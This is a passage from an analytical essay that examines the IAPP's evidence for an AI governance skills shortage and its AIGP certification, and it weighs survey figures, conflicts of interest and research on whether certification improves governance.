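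Part of the difficulty is that the work requires several kinds of knowledge at once. Assessing the logistics company's hiring tool, for example, requires knowledge of data protection law, discrimination law and statistics. ISACA's *Reframing the way organizations think about privacy*, an article on the association's 2025 privacy survey, uses the word "unicorn" for staff who have mastered law, compliance and technology. The IAPP's public description of the 2023 report doesn't quantify the shortage, so readers can't tell whether a few participants complained of it or nearly all of them.

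### How the IAPP used the report

On 10 May 2023, four months after publishing the report, the IAPP launched its AI Governance Center, which was to offer a newsletter, an annual conference, training and a certification. The IAPP's announcement and its letter to members both said that over 50% of respondents designing AI governance approaches were building on privacy programs, and that over 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. The IAPP used these figures as part of its case for the Center, since the next sentence of the letter begins "For these reasons" and says that the board had unanimously approved the Center.

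The IAPP developed that case in an essay, *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Its argument has five steps:

1. Organizations need people to put AI rules into practice.
2. Privacy staff already do some of this work.
3. Their skills transfer to AI governance.
4. There are too few qualified people.
5. Training and certification will close the gap.

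The 2023 report gives reasonable support for hiring more staff. Most participants said that high-level declarations had not yet led to clear requirements for developers, and someone has to write those requirements. But a lack of staff was only part of the cause, since participants also wanted agreed definitions of harm and common tools for detecting bias, which a new employee could not supply alone.

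Privacy staff were plausibly also doing some of the work already, but the two figures are only indirect evidence of this because they measure the reuse of procedures. Hughes, the IAPP's president, went well beyond the figures when he told Tech Brew that in over half of cases AI governance was "already landing on" the privacy leader's desk. In the survey the IAPP ran soon afterwards, privacy teams led AI governance at only 16% of organizations.

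The evidence that privacy skills transfer to AI work is weaker. The report shows that many organizations thought their privacy procedures worth reusing, but researchers can't learn from interviews and workshops whether privacy staff do AI work well. To find out, they could ask privacy staff and, say, a group of internal auditors to assess the same AI system, then compare what each group missed.

Hughes told Tech Brew that privacy professionals had "massively transferable skills" but needed to learn about algorithmic bias, tests for discrimination, content moderation and intellectual property. The IAPP's essay likewise calls existing professionals "only a partial solution". The case for the Center depends on privacy skills transferring well enough to make a privacy association a sensible place to get a certificate, but not so completely that privacy staff don't need one. The report's published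 findings don't measure how much privacy staff would have to learn.

### How large the shortage is

The IAPP's essay predicts that organizations will soon need hundreds of thousands of AI governance professionals, but doesn't explain the estimate. In the IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (October 2023), Hughes used a different measure, citing a "workforce gap" because 60% of organizations had an AI governance function or would probably set one up within twelve months, but only 20% had a designated AI governance professional.

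This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 60% includes organizations that had not yet set up a function. If only half of that 60% had one, the comparison would be 30% against 20%, a gap of 10 points instead of 40. Some of the existing functions may also have been committees whose members all had other jobs.

Two more figures are easy to misattribute to the 2023 report. In the spring 2023 survey, 33% of respondents cited a lack of professional training and certification for AI governance professionals as a challenge, and 31% cited a lack of qualified professionals. LaLonde and Kanthasamy give these percentages directly after the January report's "more than 50%" and "more than 40%", and only the words "Of survey respondents" mark the change of source. The IAPP's press release of 5 December 2023 shows that they come from the later survey.

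The IAPP could not have used these figures to decide whether to create the Center. The survey ran for five weeks and ended in July, so it started in the last days of May at the earliest, more than two weeks after the Center's launch.

LaLonde and Kanthasamy found that respondents who used AI complained more often about a lack of control over its deployment than about training and certification, and 56% thought their organization did not fully understand its benefits and risks. The pace of technical change concerned 45%, and the pace of regulatory change 42%.

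A year later, only 13% of respondents named a lack of professional training or certification as a challenge, according to the IAPP's 2025 report. New courses, including the IAPP's own, may have met much of the demand by then. But the question's wording had changed, and the IAPP may have asked a different group, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The 2025 report gives two figures for the shortage of qualified people, 23.5% in its summary and 31% in a chart. They may have different bases. If 23.5% is a share of all respondents and the chart covers only the 77% who were working on AI governance, the chart's figure should be

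23.5% / 0.77 ≈ 30.5%

which rounds to 31%. This is a guess, but it fits. Both figures refer to "qualified AI professionals", which could include engineers and data scientists, so the 31% doesn't show that the shortage of governance specialists was unchanged since 2023.

The IAPP also reports that only 10 of 671 organizations, or 1.5%, would need no additional staff in the next twelve months. This is weak evidence of a severe shortage, because the other 98.5% would include any organization that wanted just one more person, and 78% of respondents chose the lowest band above zero, one to ten people. The full report describes the same answers as the number of people organizations expected "to task with AI governance", which could include existing employees with new duties. Only 8% of organizations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time.

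Employers may have been as short of money as they were of candidates, and certifying more people does little for an employer that can't afford to hire them. In the same survey, 64% of respondents said their AI governance budget was insufficient. Privacy teams, which would supply many of the candidates for training, face similar pressure. In ISACA's 2026 survey, half of respondents expected their privacy budget to shrink over the following year and 22% expected it to grow.

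### What the AIGP tests

The IAPP launched online training for its new certification, Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), on 2 October 2023. Ten days later, the IAPP (2023) named Ashley Casovan, who had led development of the Canadian government's policy on responsible AI, as the AI Governance Center's first managing director. When the IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024, over 4,000 people had signed up for the training. The first candidates were to take the exam on 4 April at the association's Global Privacy Summit.

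The current exam outline took effect in February 2026. According to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), candidates have three hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, some based on case studies, and should study for at least 30 hours. The exam covers the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, the development of AI systems, and their deployment and use.

In 2024 the IAPP said the certificate demonstrates that its holder "can ensure safety and trust" in AI. The study guide also refers to a "fundamental understanding" of AI governance, which is closer to what a multiple-choice exam can measure. In one sample question, candidates must identify the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. The correct answer is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms, but a candidate could know this without being able to test whether the logistics company's tool overlooks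 qualified women.

### Whether certification improves governance

To argue that training and certification will close the gap, the IAPP relies mainly on a comparison with privacy. It recalls in its essay that demand for privacy professionals grew exponentially after laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required organizations to designate a qualified person. Many organizations were still catching up long after the GDPR took effect. The IAPP concludes that building the privacy profession earlier would have reduced the shortage, and that building the AI governance profession should not wait for AI laws.

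This is a good argument for training people early, but a weaker one for certification. The IAPP had been certifying privacy professionals for more than a decade before the GDPR began to apply in 2018, and the shortage arose anyway. According to the essay, legal duties caused the surge in demand. The GDPR requires some organizations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge, but it doesn't require a particular certificate. The AI Act requires trained and competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but it creates no general post like the data protection officer.

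In the IAPP's 2025 report, Heather Domin, who holds the AIGP and runs responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech, says the certification stands out when recruiting. This suggests that it can help someone get a job, but it doesn't show that certification makes AI systems safer. The available evidence doesn't include a direct test, which would compare how well similar organizations govern AI with and without certified staff.

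The most relevant independent study, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), is about AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. It was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two non-profits that study technology policy, and draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts. Nearly all of them thought some form of certification or accreditation would be useful, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organization.

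Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". Clients may not know which certificates show real ability and which, as one interviewee put it, "just look nice". Experienced practitioners have little reason to take an exam, so a certificate could become a sign that someone is new to the field. Courses can also go out of date as AI and the law change. A person with a general certificate might wrongly assume that it qualifies them to judge a medical or financial system. A small group of people, some with a stake in certification, foresaw these risks, so the study doesn't show how often such problems occur.

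Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, draw on management research to identify two common ways certification fails: organizations display the symbol without changing their practice, or the program doesn't achieve its goals. A company could have the first problem with the AIGP if it paid for ten employees to pass the exam but gave none of them the authority to delay a product.

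Evidence from financial auditing is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, cites research on Belgium, where auditors made fewer errors and became more independent after standards shifted towards fixed rules. The study favors training and accreditation for outside AI auditors. However, the Belgian change was to the rules for carrying out an audit, so it provides little evidence about the effect of certifying individuals, and even less about employees who govern AI inside their own company.

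Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, with separate tracks for different specialisms. The IAPP's later research is consistent with this. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* of 30 September 2026 sorts AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It draws on public job profiles that the IAPP collected from several regions and industries between January and July 2026, as well as the IAPP's own surveys and outside research, including *Going pro?*. Casovan found that the work was spread across many roles.

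The AIGP, by contrast, is a single certificate without specializations. It could give a lawyer and an engineer a shared vocabulary, but it can't show that either could do the other's job. Casovan hopes to link the job profiles to education in future versions of the framework, once the market has matured.

### Who gains from a reported gap

Both publishers of the 2023 report stood to benefit from a finding that organizations lacked skills. The IAPP already sold privacy certifications, as Bloomberg Law noted when the Center opened. The AIGP exam initially cost $649 for members and $799 for others. If all of the first 4,000 people to sign up for training had taken the exam at the member price, they would have paid about $2.6 million, not counting the training. AIGP holders must also keep up their IAPP membership or pay a maintenance fee, which is $250 for two years according to the 2026 guide.

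FTI sells advice on subjects including data privacy and information governance, according to Consulting Magazine's *In-Depth Report Details Global and Critical Data-Related Trends Across Corporate Functions* (2023). FTI Technology now also advertises its work preparing a client for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

These interests are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't make the findings false. The 2023 report offers little such evidence on skills.

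The IAPP is a not-for-profit association with no shareholders, but it still needs income, and new certificates bring in both fees and members. The Center had 17 outside advisers when it opened, including three academics and officials from the US and Singapore. Their role was to advise the Center and did not include checking the study, which the IAPP had already published. Five of the advisers were chief privacy officers at large companies, and three of those companies, Google, IBM and Microsoft, later joined more than 40 organizations that promised to train staff in AI governance.

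A better defense is that others have reported similar shortages. ISACA's *Privacy staff shortages continue amid increasing demand for these roles* (2023) describes staffing and skills gaps found in a survey of 1,890 people who work in or know about privacy. According to Digitalisation World's *94% of businesses acknowledge a privacy skills gap* (2023), ISACA urged companies to respond with training. But ISACA also sells training and credentials, so it has the same kind of interest as the IAPP. Its survey was also about privacy rather than AI governance.

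The UK government has less to gain than the IAPP from reporting a skills shortage. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that the government's technology department, while preparing a roadmap for AI assurance, found shortages of talent and skills among the firms that provide it. The department consulted those firms, among others, but its finding is still the best sign that the shortage is more than a sales argument. The law firm Burges Salmon says that the UK's national accreditation body had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance, which leaves employers with little independent help in choosing between them.

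To limit such conflicts of interest among auditors of the leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties, and an oversight body whose board has significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. The IAPP combines more roles: it estimates the shortage, sells the training, sets the exam and counts many of the people who pass among its members.
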